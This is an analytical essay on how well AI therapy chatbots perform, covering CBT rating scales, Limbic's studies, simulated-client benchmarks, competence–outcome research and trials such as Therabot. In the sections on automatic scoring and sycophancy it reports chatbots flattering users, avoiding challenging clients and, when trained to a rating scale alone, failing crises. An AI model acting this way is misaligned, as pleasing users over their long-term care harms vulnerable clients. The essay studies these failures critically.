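Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) in 1980 to measure how competently a therapist delivers a CBT session. Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) has eleven items. Trained raters score each from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66, and researchers usually treat 40 as the threshold for competence. Six items cover general skills, such as setting an agenda and using time well, and the other five cover CBT itself. On the homework item, a therapist who sets none gets 0, one who reviews last week's task and sets a standard new one gets 4, and a 6 requires a task that seems tailored to the client.

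Warmth counts for less here than in most ratings of written replies. Understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration are worth at most 18 points together, so a chatbot can't reach 40 just by being kind. It also has to show skills such as guided discovery (using questions to help clients reach their own conclusions).

The scale has no separate item for handling suicide risk. Raters are supposed to ignore whether the client changed when they score the items for strategy and technique, so a session could get full marks on both without helping her. The scores alone also don't show whether clients of high-scoring therapists recover more often.

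Simon Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Structure of Competence*, analysed the scores of 1,264 sessions by 413 therapists at American community agencies. Sessions averaged 20 points before the therapists trained in CBT and 39 at the six-month follow-up. The scale is clearly sensitive to training, and an AI system's chance of beating "therapists" depends a lot on which therapists it is compared with. Over the whole sample, the therapists scored highest on interpersonal effectiveness (4.0) and lowest on homework (2.1). An LLM instructed to assign homework should rarely forget, so it can gain points where therapists are weakest.

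### How well raters agree

Trained raters often disagree about the same session. Researchers measure agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when two scores for the same session are no closer than scores for different sessions. *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools* (Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson, 2019) cites a review of 20 studies of the CTRS and its variants, in which agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.98, with a median of 0.65. In the paper's own study, six experienced tutors scored 25 videos of trainee therapists on a revised version of the scale. Their agreement was only 0.42, although they met every year to keep their scoring consistent.

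An early study of the CTRS found agreement between raters of 0.59. If scores are as spread out as in Goldberg's sample, that implies a typical error of about 7 points in one rater's total, so a session that should score 40 could easily get 33 or 47. Partly for this reason, *The quality of research exploring in-session measures of CBT competence* (Rayson, Waddington and Hare, 2022) recommends two assessors for each session.

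High agreement may only mean that raters have learned to score alike. In one trial that Roth and colleagues describe, two raters from the research team agreed at 0.94, but agreement fell to 0.47 when an outside expert was added. Raters seem to agree more easily on pass-or-fail decisions. *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* reports agreement of only 0.61 on total scores for 15 sessions, but the raters agreed in 93% of cases on whether a session had reached the passing score of 40.

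Roth's raters disagreed partly over how to score therapists who set up a technique correctly but applied it to something that wasn't central to the client's problem. Some gave low marks, and others gave high marks because the set-up was skilful. A chatbot's score could also depend heavily on which kind of rater it gets, because clinicians in the Danish study of written messages described the LLM's replies as polished but generic.

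The scale's manual also warns of a halo effect, in which raters who think a therapist is good give high marks for everything. A fluent transcript could have the same effect. Averaging scores across many sessions and raters removes most random error, but not a preference that all the raters share.

### Limbic's comparison with licensed therapists

The strongest result for AI comes from Limbic, a company that supplies mental health AI to health systems, including Britain's National Health Service (NHS). *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a study in which 227 people took part in live, unscripted text sessions. Some talked to a licensed CBT therapist, some to a plain LLM (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), and some to one of the same LLMs with the "Limbic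 Layer", the company's clinical reasoning software. Then 22 clinicians scored the transcripts on the CTRS without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. Limbic describes the study as randomised and double-blind. Its own researchers led the study, and all the figures here come from the company.

The LLMs with the added software outscored both the plain LLMs and the therapists on every skill assessed. Their CTRS scores averaged 43% higher than the plain LLMs', and the software helped all four models about equally. If a plain LLM scored 30, a 43% increase would bring it to about 43, above the usual threshold for competence. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that clinicians also preferred the enhanced agents to plain LLMs 82.7% of the time. Both figures are good evidence for the software, but neither is a comparison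 with therapists.

The company's main figure for that comparison is that 74.3% of the AI sessions scored above the cutoff for the top 10% of human sessions. If both sets of scores have the same bell-shaped spread, the average AI session scored nearly two standard deviations above the average human one and better than about 97% of human sessions. ChatGPT's lead over therapists in the study of couples' vignettes was much smaller, at about half a standard deviation. However, Limbic links the 74.3% figure to "clinician wellbeing ratings" in its web summary, so the gap on the CTRS may be different.

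Either the AI sessions were much better or they had features that raters reliably reward, such as an explicit structure. Random disagreement between raters can't explain such a wide gap, because it would tend to blur any difference. The participants' own ratings of the AI and the therapists were statistically indistinguishable, so they don't seem to have noticed much difference. They may be poor judges of CBT technique, or the extra skill that clinicians saw may have mattered little to them.

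Limbic doesn't report how many therapists there were or how well the 22 clinicians agreed. Suppose five therapists conducted the 75 sessions. In the sample that Goldberg and colleagues studied, differences between therapists accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. If the same were true here, the 75 sessions would provide about as much information as 28 independent ones, or less if therapists differ more. Twenty-eight would still be enough to detect a gap this large, but five therapists would be too few to represent the profession.

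### Recovery among Limbic's users

Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people using its app outside the experiment. Some were members of the public in North America, and others were NHS patients who were also being treated by a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 51.7% of users with the highest exposure to the Limbic Layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with lower exposure.

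This doesn't show that the software raised the recovery rate by 19 percentage points, because nobody randomly assigned users to high or low exposure. The software does much more during structured therapeutic work than during open conversation, so someone who works through a CBT exercise gets far more exposure than someone who opens the app to complain about a manager. People who do the exercises may be more motivated or less ill, and so more likely to recover anyway.

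Differences in motivation could produce the whole gap. Suppose that motivated users recover 60% of the time and other users 25%, and that the software helps neither group. If 77% of the high-exposure users are motivated and only 23% of the low-exposure users are, the recovery rates will be 52% and 33%. Real users may not be so sharply divided by motivation, so the software could well account for some of the gap, but these data can't show how much.

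If NHS patients' therapists encouraged them to do structured work in the app, the high-exposure group may also have had more or better human therapy. The analysis covered an average of only 2.2 conversations per user. If those were all the conversations they had, the software is unlikely to have produced the whole difference in recovery. Limbic calls the pattern a dose–response relationship, meaning that recovery rises with exposure, but differences in motivation could produce the same pattern. The company could get a much better estimate of the software's effect by switching it on for a random half of new users and comparing recovery, as researchers have done in trials of other chatbots.

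### A human win and a near tie

A study in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025) had the opposite result. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees used the CTRS to score two typed sessions based on the same clinical scenario, one by a therapist and one by ChatGPT-3.5. Of the raters, 29% considered the therapist highly effective, and fewer than 10% said the same of ChatGPT. For setting an agenda, the therapist got the highest marks from 52% of raters and ChatGPT from 28%. The two got similar ratings for understanding the patient, but raters found ChatGPT more rigid and impersonal. The researchers concluded that AI therapy is unsuitable for use on its own.

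That conclusion is much too broad for the evidence. All 75 people read the same two transcripts, so their ratings are good evidence about those transcripts but very little evidence about therapists and chatbots in general. Brunswik made the same complaint about psychologists who tested many people in a single situation. ChatGPT-3.5 was also an old model by May 2025, when the researchers presented the study. The association's announcement doesn't mention blinding, so the raters may have known which transcript was ChatGPT's.

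Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, tested a chatbot with many more clients: 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry or perfectionism. Each student had one 30-minute CBT session. One LLM wrote the messages while another tracked the time and signaled when to move to the next stage. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts, knowing they came from a chatbot.

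The chatbot averaged 38.1 points after adjustment, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies, and it reached 40 in 30 of 65 sessions. The size of this gap depends on which human studies one includes. The chatbot's scores did not differ significantly from those in the six studies the researchers judged high quality, and were about half a standard deviation above those in the five medium-quality studies. The overall gap must therefore come mostly from the remaining studies, presumably the weakest.

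According to Dolan's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (2026), the chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration. It was worse at identifying a client's key beliefs, guiding clients to their own insights and adapting techniques to the individual. Herbener was surprised by how much its skill varied between sessions. He also thinks chatbots may need new kinds of assessment to detect tendencies such as sycophancy.

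Comparing scores across studies is risky because separate groups of raters can use different standards. A 38 from Danish graduate students may not mean the same as a 38 from the American experts who rated Goldberg's therapists. Still, the chatbot's score would have to greatly overstate its skill for it to perform like a therapist with no CBT training.

### Why the results differ

| Study | AI system | Human comparison | Raters | Result |
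| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollwage and colleagues | Four LLMs with clinical software | Licensed CBT therapists | 22 clinicians, blinded | AI well ahead |
| American Psychiatric Association | ChatGPT-3.5 | One transcript | 75 professionals and trainees | Human ahead |
| Herbener and colleagues | LLM guided by a second LLM | Averages from earlier studies | Graduate students, not blinded | AI slightly behind |

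The added software is the best-supported explanation for the different results, because Limbic compared the same LLMs with and without it. A plain, older model could lose to a therapist while a newer one with the added software wins. The number of therapists also matters, because one unusually good therapist could have decided the result presented to the psychiatrists, and a few poor ones could have exaggerated Limbic's result.

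Typing probably puts therapists at a disadvantage, as written vignettes do. To earn the CTRS's top mark for understanding, a therapist must also convey that understanding through tone or other non-verbal responses. Typing is also slower than talking. A therapist who types 40 words a minute for half of a 50-minute session can write 1,000 words, about as much as they could say in seven minutes. A chatbot can write that much in a minute or so, which leaves more time to review homework and summarize. The therapist in the psychiatrists' study won despite having to type, so the disadvantage isn't always decisive. None of the three studies measured how large it was. A clinic that offers face-to-face appointments would need to compare the chatbot with those appointments.

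Raters may also expect every reply to display the method. In *Mind Companion* (2026), eleven mental health professionals compared GPT-5.2's replies with a human therapist's real replies without knowing which was which. They judged 90% of the AI system's replies consistent with acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT, but 38% of the therapist's. Skilled therapists don't necessarily demonstrate a technique each time they speak, whereas an LLM told to follow a method may. Seven of the eleven raters had only basic knowledge of this therapy or none, which could have made obvious signs of it more persuasive to them.

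### Simulated clients and automatic scoring

Reviewing a session by hand often takes longer than the session itself, so researchers increasingly use LLMs to play the client and other LLMs to score the conversation.

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) has one LLM play a patient with a set of beliefs and symptoms while another acts as the therapist, with five turns each. A third LLM scores each conversation on the CTRS and flags safety failures, such as ignoring an imminent risk. To check this scorer, two licensed practitioners rated 116 conversations, about a fifth of them jointly. The correlation between the two practitioners' rankings averaged 0.58, and the best automatic scorer's correlation with the practitioners averaged 0.56. That scorer therefore agreed with the practitioners about as well as they agreed with each other, which was not very well. On guided discovery, the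 practitioners' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.23.

The researchers then used the automatic scores to train a small LLM. Experts who didn't know which version they were reading gave it an average of 0.15 out of 1 before training and 0.57 afterwards. On the full CTRS, that would be a rise from about 10 points to 38. Adding CBT terms or extra words to a conversation did not raise the automatic score, so the improvement wasn't just jargon. The model also improved at guided discovery and applying techniques, where the experts had agreed least, even though the training reward left these out.

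Higher skill scores did not guarantee safety. Experts found that the trained model failed to address a crisis in 20% of conversations, down from 50%. As judged by the automatic scorer, the average rate of safety failures was 38% before training, 13% after training with safety in the reward, and 43% after training without it. Training a chatbot only to score well on the CTRS could therefore leave it no safer.

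Huang and colleagues also tried their scorer on 133 counselling sessions led by humans. It could tell good sessions from poor ones, giving them average scores of 0.41 and 0.13 respectively. The small trained LLM got 0.59 from the same scorer, but this doesn't show that it beat good counsellors. The human sessions used motivational interviewing, and the scorer uses a CBT scale, which gives lower scores to counsellors who are practising something else.

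Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) put more effort into the simulated clients in *CARE-Bench*. They built 500 from published Chinese counselling cases, and ten psychologists talked to them and wrote rules to make them more realistic. Under one rule, a stubborn client disputes suggestions at first and reveals helplessness only later. Two professionals tested 50 of the clients and rated them 6.25 out of 7 for authenticity, but only 4.08 for how much they challenged the counsellor.

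GPT-4o scored six LLMs' sessions with these clients for the relationship, empathy and counselling skill. On a sample of 100 sessions, its consistency with two psychologists averaged 0.72. The LLMs were particularly weak at confronting clients who contradicted themselves, and tended to keep the conversation pleasant instead. They also did worse with disagreeable or emotionally unstable clients, and repeatedly advised some of the unstable ones to calm down, which didn't help. These weaknesses fit Herbener's finding that a chatbot struggled to adapt to individuals. No human counsellors took the test, so its scores can be used to rank the LLMs but not to show that any of them beats a person.

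Even carefully designed simulated clients may be too easy to counsel. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling in Japanese, experts rated the clients 4.65 out of 10 for naturalness and described them as compliant, formal and repetitive, with little resistance. The LLM scorers often rewarded a respectful tone and clear structure in sessions with little emotional depth. The experts' ratings are also an uncertain standard, because the reliability of a single expert's ratings was no higher than 0.26 on any of the five measures.

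*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.69 between LLMs' and experts' scores across 13 studies. Correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with open-ended counselling towards the bottom. Even when the correlation is high, LLMs can mark too generously. An LLM that gave every session ten points too many would rank them all correctly but still pass many that experts would fail.

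Real sessions are longer and messier than simulated ones. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs answer 60 yes-or-no questions about each of 30 hour-long sessions of CBT for people with psychotic disorders or similarly serious illness. The best result was 72% accuracy against expert supervisors' answers, with the supervisors' yes and no answers weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. A supervisor with hundreds of recordings could use such a system to choose which to review first, but it makes too many mistakes to certify a therapist or a chatbot by itself.

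## Whether higher ratings mean clients get better

Session ratings are useful to a clinic mainly for predicting which clients will recover, and among human therapists they predict this only weakly. Some reviews find that therapists with higher competence ratings get slightly better results, while others find no difference. Clients' reports of how well they work with their therapist predict improvement more reliably. A chatbot's higher ratings are therefore a reason to expect a small benefit, if they reflect the same qualities as a therapist's ratings.

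### Competence and adherence

Researchers who score recorded sessions usually separate adherence, how closely the therapist follows the prescribed method, from competence, how skilfully they use it. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, combined the results of 36 studies. Clients' outcomes had a correlation of 0.02 with adherence and 0.07 with competence, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Matthew Smout's summary, *The effect of therapist competence in psychological therapies on client outcomes*, gives a 95% interval for competence of −0.07 to 0.20, which is roughly the range of values compatible with the data. The correlation for competence was stronger in depression, at 0.28, but that figure comes from at most four studies.

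Later reviews found different correlations between therapist competence and client outcomes. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, found a correlation of only 0.03 in therapy for children and adolescents. Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues (2014) analysed seven CBT studies and found 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression.

The largest review of adult therapy is Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*. In 27 studies that treated every client as a separate piece of evidence, the correlation between therapist competence and client outcome was 0.17. But this method can count one gifted therapist with 40 clients as 40 confirmations that competence helps. In the seven studies that accounted for clients sharing a therapist, the correlation was 0.03.

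The lower figure is a good reason to doubt the higher one, but it doesn't refute it. The seven studies behind it included only 517 clients, and their interval, from −0.15 to 0.21, includes 0.17. Adjusting for differences between therapists can also remove part of what a clinic wants to know, which is whether clients do better with one provider than another.

Ratings may be most useful at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study of CBT by Branson and colleagues in which outcomes did not improve steadily with therapists' competence, although the most competent 10% of therapists had better outcomes and the least competent 10% had the worst. A clinic could reasonably reject a chatbot for a low score but would have little reason to prefer one that scores 50 to one that scores 45.

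Adherence deserves even less weight. Power and colleagues found no significant link between adherence and outcome, and they cite a study in which clients did best when therapists followed the manual moderately closely. GPT-5.2's large lead over a therapist in adherence to acceptance and commitment therapy would therefore barely help a clinic predict which clients would recover.

### The working relationship

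The therapeutic alliance is the bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Researchers usually measure it by asking clients how much they agree with statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other." *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 samples, totaling more than 30,000 clients, and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome. The correlation was almost the same for therapy over the internet, so it doesn't seem to depend on meeting in person.

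| Review | What people rated | Correlation with outcome | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Webb and colleagues | Competence | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.20 |
| Collyer and colleagues | Competence, with young clients | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| Power and colleagues, 27 studies | Competence | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
| Power and colleagues, 7 studies | Competence, allowing for shared therapists | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.21 |
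| Flückiger and colleagues | Alliance | 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

A good alliance takes more than being agreeable. Flückiger and colleagues reproduce part of a fifth therapy session in which a man with severe worries tells his therapist that he trusts him, as the expert, to show him the best way forward. The therapist thanks him but says they need to decide that together. The man then admits that he finds his thought diary silly and is afraid of what an honest look at himself might lead to. The therapist asks whether the man's wife is reading the diary. Someone who had accepted the compliment and given instructions might have pleased him more but never learned why he was avoiding the exercise.

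### A short test that predicted outcomes

The best evidence that a test outside therapy can predict clients' results comes from Timothy Anderson, a psychologist at Ohio University. His test of "facilitative interpersonal skills" uses eight short videos in which actors re-enact difficult moments from real therapy. One client angrily insists that the therapist can't help, another barely speaks, and a third cares only what the therapist thinks. The test-taker answers aloud, without rehearsing, and trained raters score the answers for qualities such as warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and the ability to form a working bond.

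*Therapist Effects* (Anderson, Ogles and colleagues, 2009) compared the test scores of 25 therapists at a university counselling centre with the progress of 1,141 of their clients. Clients of the higher-scoring therapists improved faster. The therapists' descriptions of their own social skills did not predict progress once the researchers took the test scores into account. But more than three-quarters of the outcome data came from before the test, so success with clients could have made some therapists more confident when they took it. The main analysis also excluded one therapist with very unusual results.

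A later study avoided the timing problem by testing 44 graduate students before they trained as therapists. Their scores predicted how much their 117 clients improved, at least in therapies of fewer than eight sessions, as Slavin-Mulford (2016) reports in *Therapist Characteristics that Impact Outcome*.

Anderson's team also ran a randomised trial, *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* (Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2015). They chose 23 doctoral students with high or low interpersonal skills. About half were training in clinical psychology, and the rest were studying subjects such as biology and history. Each saw about two distressed undergraduates for seven sessions. Clients of the highly skilled students improved more, while clinical training made a negligible difference. Training might matter more for people who come to a clinic with severe problems, because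 the clients in this trial were recruited through screening and weren't looking for therapy.

Raters usually agree far better about Anderson's test than about whole CBT sessions. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* reports agreement of 0.80 to 0.95 for the test in nearly all studies. But the skills it measures don't always predict outcomes. When raters scored the same skills in recordings of real sessions that were going badly, the scores showed no overall link with clients' success.

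These results are a good reason not to dismiss all short tests. Anderson's test resembles the written cases on which LLMs beat therapists, since it asks for single replies to clients who never respond. But its clients attack, withdraw or defer, and it gives marks for persuading them. The most important difference is that researchers checked its scores against real clients' outcomes. According to *Healing in a Social Context*, no earlier measure of therapists' skills outside therapy had predicted outcomes, and interviewers' ratings of trainees' clinical skill do not distinguish effective therapists from ineffective ones. A plausible test of skill can therefore fail to predict outcomes, and a clinic can't tell from the questions whether it will.

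### What a correlation is worth to clients

A correlation converts a lead in ratings into an expected difference in outcomes:

$$\text{expected gain in outcome} = r \times \text{lead in competence}$$

If therapist competence and client outcome correlate at 0.07, clients of a therapist one standard deviation above average in competence should improve by 0.07 standard deviations more than clients of an average therapist. If the correlation is 0.25, close to the figure for CBT in the 2014 analysis, they should improve by 0.25 standard deviations more. On a symptom questionnaire where clients' final scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, that difference is less than half a point at a correlation of 0.07 and 1.5 points at 0.25.

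Recovery rates are easier to picture. Suppose 50 of every 100 clients recover with the average therapist, and outcomes follow a bell-shaped curve.

| Correlation | Recoveries per 100 with a lead of one standard deviation | With a lead of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 | 53 | 56 |
| 0.17 | 57 | 63 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 70 |

The right-hand column is relevant because Limbic's main rating result implied a lead of nearly two standard deviations over therapists. If the relation between human therapists' competence and client outcomes also held for Limbic's system, and if the rating worked like a competence score, the benefit could range from modest to very large. Claiming 20 extra recoveries per 100 clients requires assuming a correlation near the top of the plausible range.

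We can check these figures against how much therapists differ. *A systematic review of therapist effects* (2018) found that which therapist a client sees explains about 5% of the variation in outcomes on average, though individual studies ranged from 0.2% to 29%. At 5%, even a perfect measure of how effective each therapist is would have a correlation of only about 0.22 (the square root of 0.05) with clients' outcomes. If ratings correlate more strongly than that, as alliance ratings do, some of the link must come from differences among clients of the same therapist.

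This doesn't set a limit for AI. Therapists have broadly similar training and methods, and a chatbot could be better or worse than any of them. But predicting the effects of such a chatbot from the human figures means extrapolating beyond the range anyone has measured.

### Why the real link could be stronger or weaker

Trials often reduce the differences in competence between therapists, which makes it harder to detect a link between competence and client outcomes. Organizers choose good therapists, train them in the same method and supervise them closely. Power and colleagues therefore suspect that competence matters more in ordinary clinics than they found.

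Correcting for this restricted range changes the correlation but not the expected improvement in outcome per rating point. Suppose that therapists' CTRS scores in a trial have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.07 with outcome. In ordinary clinics, where the standard deviation might be 10 points, the correlation would be about 0.14. A chatbot's 10-point lead would be two standard deviations in the trial and one in the clinics, so the expected gain in outcome would be 0.14 standard deviations in both. A company that multiplied the clinic correlation by the trial lead would get 0.28, twice the correct figure.

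Unreliable ratings also make a real correlation look weaker than it is. Statisticians can correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Using the agreement between raters of 0.59 from an early study of the CTRS, 0.07 becomes 0.09 and 0.17 becomes 0.22. The correction should probably be larger, since raters in the studies that Power's team reviewed scored only about a third of sessions on average, and a therapist may do better in some sessions than others. Even so, correcting only for disagreement between raters can't raise a correlation of 0.07 to 0.25.

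Other problems make the link look stronger than it is. A client who arrives with her homework done, knowing what she wants to discuss, makes it easy for her therapist to score well on homework and pacing. She was also more likely to recover whoever treated her. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* mentions that patients influence therapists' behaviour in this way as a reason to rate several sessions. Clients' improvement may also raise the ratings. When a study had rated competence at several points, Power's team used the rating closest to the end of therapy, and by then some clients had already improved and were presumably easier to work with.

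The same doubt applies to the alliance, because people who already feel better may think more highly of their therapist. Differences that exist before therapy don't seem to explain the link. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, which covers 60 samples, found correlations between 0.23 and 0.31 whether or not the analysis adjusted for clients' characteristics at intake and other aspects of therapy, such as competence. But intake data can't show whether clients began to improve early in therapy, before they rated the alliance. Comparing therapists gives stronger evidence, since luck in which clients a therapist gets should even out over a large caseload. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results.

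Competence and the alliance may overlap, since the link between competence and outcome in the review by Webb and colleagues was weaker in studies that controlled for the alliance. Competent therapists may help partly by building a good relationship, or cooperative clients may raise ratings of both competence and the alliance, and these data fit either explanation.

For planning, a health service could reasonably assume a correlation of 0.07 to 0.17 for therapy in general. It could assume a higher correlation for anxiety treatment, where Power and colleagues found 0.34, but that subgroup figure doesn't account for clients who share a therapist.

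### Ratings that a chatbot earns by pleasing people

All these correlations come from people, and a chatbot can get its ratings for different reasons. Suppose that therapists' ratings depend equally on skill and a pleasant manner, that the two are unrelated, and that only skill helps clients. A therapist who scores two points above average will then typically have one extra point of skill and one of manner, so the rating predicts outcomes fairly well. A chatbot could gain both points from its manner, and its clients would then get none of the benefit that the human correlation predicts.

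Training a chatbot on people's approval makes this more likely, because agreeing with them is often the easiest way to get it. A man with social anxiety might tell a chatbot that he wants to skip his sister's wedding. If it tells him to protect his peace, he feels relieved and gives it five stars. A therapist would probably help him plan how to attend for an hour, though he would enjoy that conversation less. If he stays home, he may find the next invitation harder to accept.

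In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model too flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the few users who tried the update had seemed to like it. This shows that users can like a model more even when its developer judges it to be worse, although OpenAI wasn't measuring anyone's mental health.

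LLMs' reluctance to challenge clients, in the Chinese simulations and the Danish written replies, may be part of the same problem. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Psychotherapy with AI (EBP-AI)* lists sycophancy among the limitations of current LLMs, along with putting short-term helpfulness ahead of long-term clinical benefit. It also notes that most conversations with LLMs last minutes, while most proven treatments last months. A rating at the end of a conversation can't reflect what happens over those months. This evidence doesn't show how much benefit, if any, clients lose to sycophancy. To measure that, researchers would need to give similar clients more and less agreeable versions of the same chatbot and track their symptoms.

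Flattery is less likely to win high ratings from experts than from users, because scales such as the CTRS also reward technique. But training a model to score well on any scale can neglect what the scale doesn't measure, as Huang and colleagues found with safety.

Researchers could repeat Anderson's work with chatbots to test whether a chatbot's ratings predict its clients' outcomes. They would need perhaps 25 systems, each with its own clients, because even a thousand clients of one chatbot can't show whether higher-rated chatbots get better results. Few organizations could run such a study, and some of the systems would be obsolete before it ended. Measuring client outcomes for the one chatbot a clinic wants to use would be simpler.

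### Whether feeling understood helps by itself

A chatbot's warmth could also matter more than the competence figures imply. Power and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis in which therapists' empathy accounted for 7.8% of the variation in outcomes, a correlation of about 0.28. That is as strong as the link between the therapeutic alliance and outcomes, and empathy is where LLMs have most clearly outscored therapists. If clients improve because they feel understood, that advantage matters even when the chatbot's technique is ordinary.

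Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025), in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, describe how feeling understood might help people get better. In their theory, people who have had bad experiences with others often become too mistrustful to learn from other people. When someone seems to understand their story accurately, they become less guarded and willing to take in new ideas, which they can then test in the rest of their lives. On this view, a reply that makes someone feel understood is already useful because it begins the treatment.

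Yirmiya and Fonagy cite studies in which people felt more heard by AI-written replies than by replies from people without professional training. But participants rated the same replies as less reliable and less attuned when they thought an AI had written them. In emotionally difficult situations, people were also willing to wait much longer for a human reply instead of taking an immediate one from an AI. Yirmiya and Fonagy doubt that a system with no feelings or commitment can earn lasting trust, and they want AI to complement therapists. Their doubt rests largely on theory, and data on clients' outcomes could prove it wrong.

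The empathy scores may not transfer directly to clients either. Most of LLMs' high empathy scores came from outside raters, and an outsider's opinion of a message differs from a client's sense over several months that someone understands her. In Limbic's study, the people in the sessions rated the AI and the therapists about equally.

If the theory is right, the better a chatbot is at making people feel understood, the more its effect on them depends on whether its advice is sound. A woman who feels that it understands her fear of a brain tumour will be more open to helpful advice, such as to delay checking her symptoms, but also to another hour of reassurance, which could keep the fear going. Yirmiya and Fonagy worry particularly about people who become too credulous when a chatbot seems to understand them.

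## Randomised trials that measured symptoms

A randomised trial can measure whether people who use a chatbot get better, rather than how skilled it seems. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to the chatbot or to a comparator such as a waiting list, a workbook or a human therapist. Motivated people should then be equally common in both groups, unlike in Limbic's comparison of heavy and light users of its software. The trials so far suggest that LLM chatbots relieve depression a little compared with no help. None shows that a chatbot working alone helps as much as effective treatment by a person.

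### Therabot and other trials with waiting lists

The best-known trial tested Therabot, an LLM that Dartmouth researchers had fine-tuned on mental health dialogues selected by experts. Michael Heinz and colleagues published the results in 2025. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the 210 participants were adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot prompted 106 of them to chat every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. The other 104 formed a waiting-list control group.

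Participants rated their depression on the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2. Anxiety and weight concerns also improved more with Therabot, each by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks. Researchers usually call an effect of that size large, though the true effects could plausibly be as small as 0.4 for anxiety and 0.3 for weight concerns.

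SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) repeats the figure that depression symptoms fell by roughly 51% among Therabot users. That figure overstates Therabot's effect because it compares users with their own earlier scores. People often volunteer for a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many then improve without treatment. People on the waiting list improved 43% as much as the Therabot group at four weeks and 53% as much at eight. The best estimate of Therabot's effect is the difference between the groups, about 3.5 points.

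A waiting list can inflate even that estimate. People waiting for a chatbot may put off looking for other help, while those who already have it may report feeling better partly because they expect to. The Mental Elf also points out that the volunteers were well educated and that about 27% were already in other treatment. The other treatment matters less, because random assignment should have split those people fairly evenly between the groups. But results from well-educated volunteers who were open to AI may not apply to everyone on a clinic's list.

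Staff also checked Therabot's replies after it had sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,600 in all, so staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. But if each of the 28 interventions involved a different person, staff stepped in for about a quarter of users. The second figure is more useful to a clinic deciding how many staff it needs.

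*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a trial of a chatbot called Wysa among NHS patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy. The researchers randomised 76 people and lost touch with 30. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, but the remaining 46 people were far too few to establish that the two groups did equally well. Given how much scores varied, the true difference could have been roughly 3 points in either direction, so Wysa might have been nearly as effective as Therabot, or it might have made people noticeably worse.

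### Workbooks and ordinary chatbots

Limbic recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression for a trial first reported in 2024. It gave some of them its app and the rest a PDF workbook with the same CBT exercises, which was a harder test for the app than comparison with a waiting list. The app combined an LLM with clinical software, as in the company's later study of rated sessions. Over six weeks, app users spent an average of 61 minutes on the material, compared with 16 minutes for workbook users.

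The extra time with the app brought no detectable extra improvement. Anxiety fell by 2.7 points with the app and 3.5 with the workbook on the GAD-7, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. Depression fell by 3.0 and 2.8 points respectively on the PHQ-9. The trial had no waiting list for comparison, so nobody can tell whether both treatments worked or both groups would have improved anyway. Much of the change probably had nothing to do with either treatment, because sixteen minutes with a workbook seems too little to explain a fall of 3.5 points.

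Limbic drew attention to the app's guided sessions, in which the chatbot explores a problem and recommends exercises for it. People who did more of these sessions had larger falls in anxiety. But users chose whether to do them, and only 30% completed at least one, so differences in motivation could again explain the result. When the company compared people who had completed a guided session with people who had read a reasonable amount of the workbook, anxiety and depression improved at similar rates, and only daily functioning improved faster with the app.

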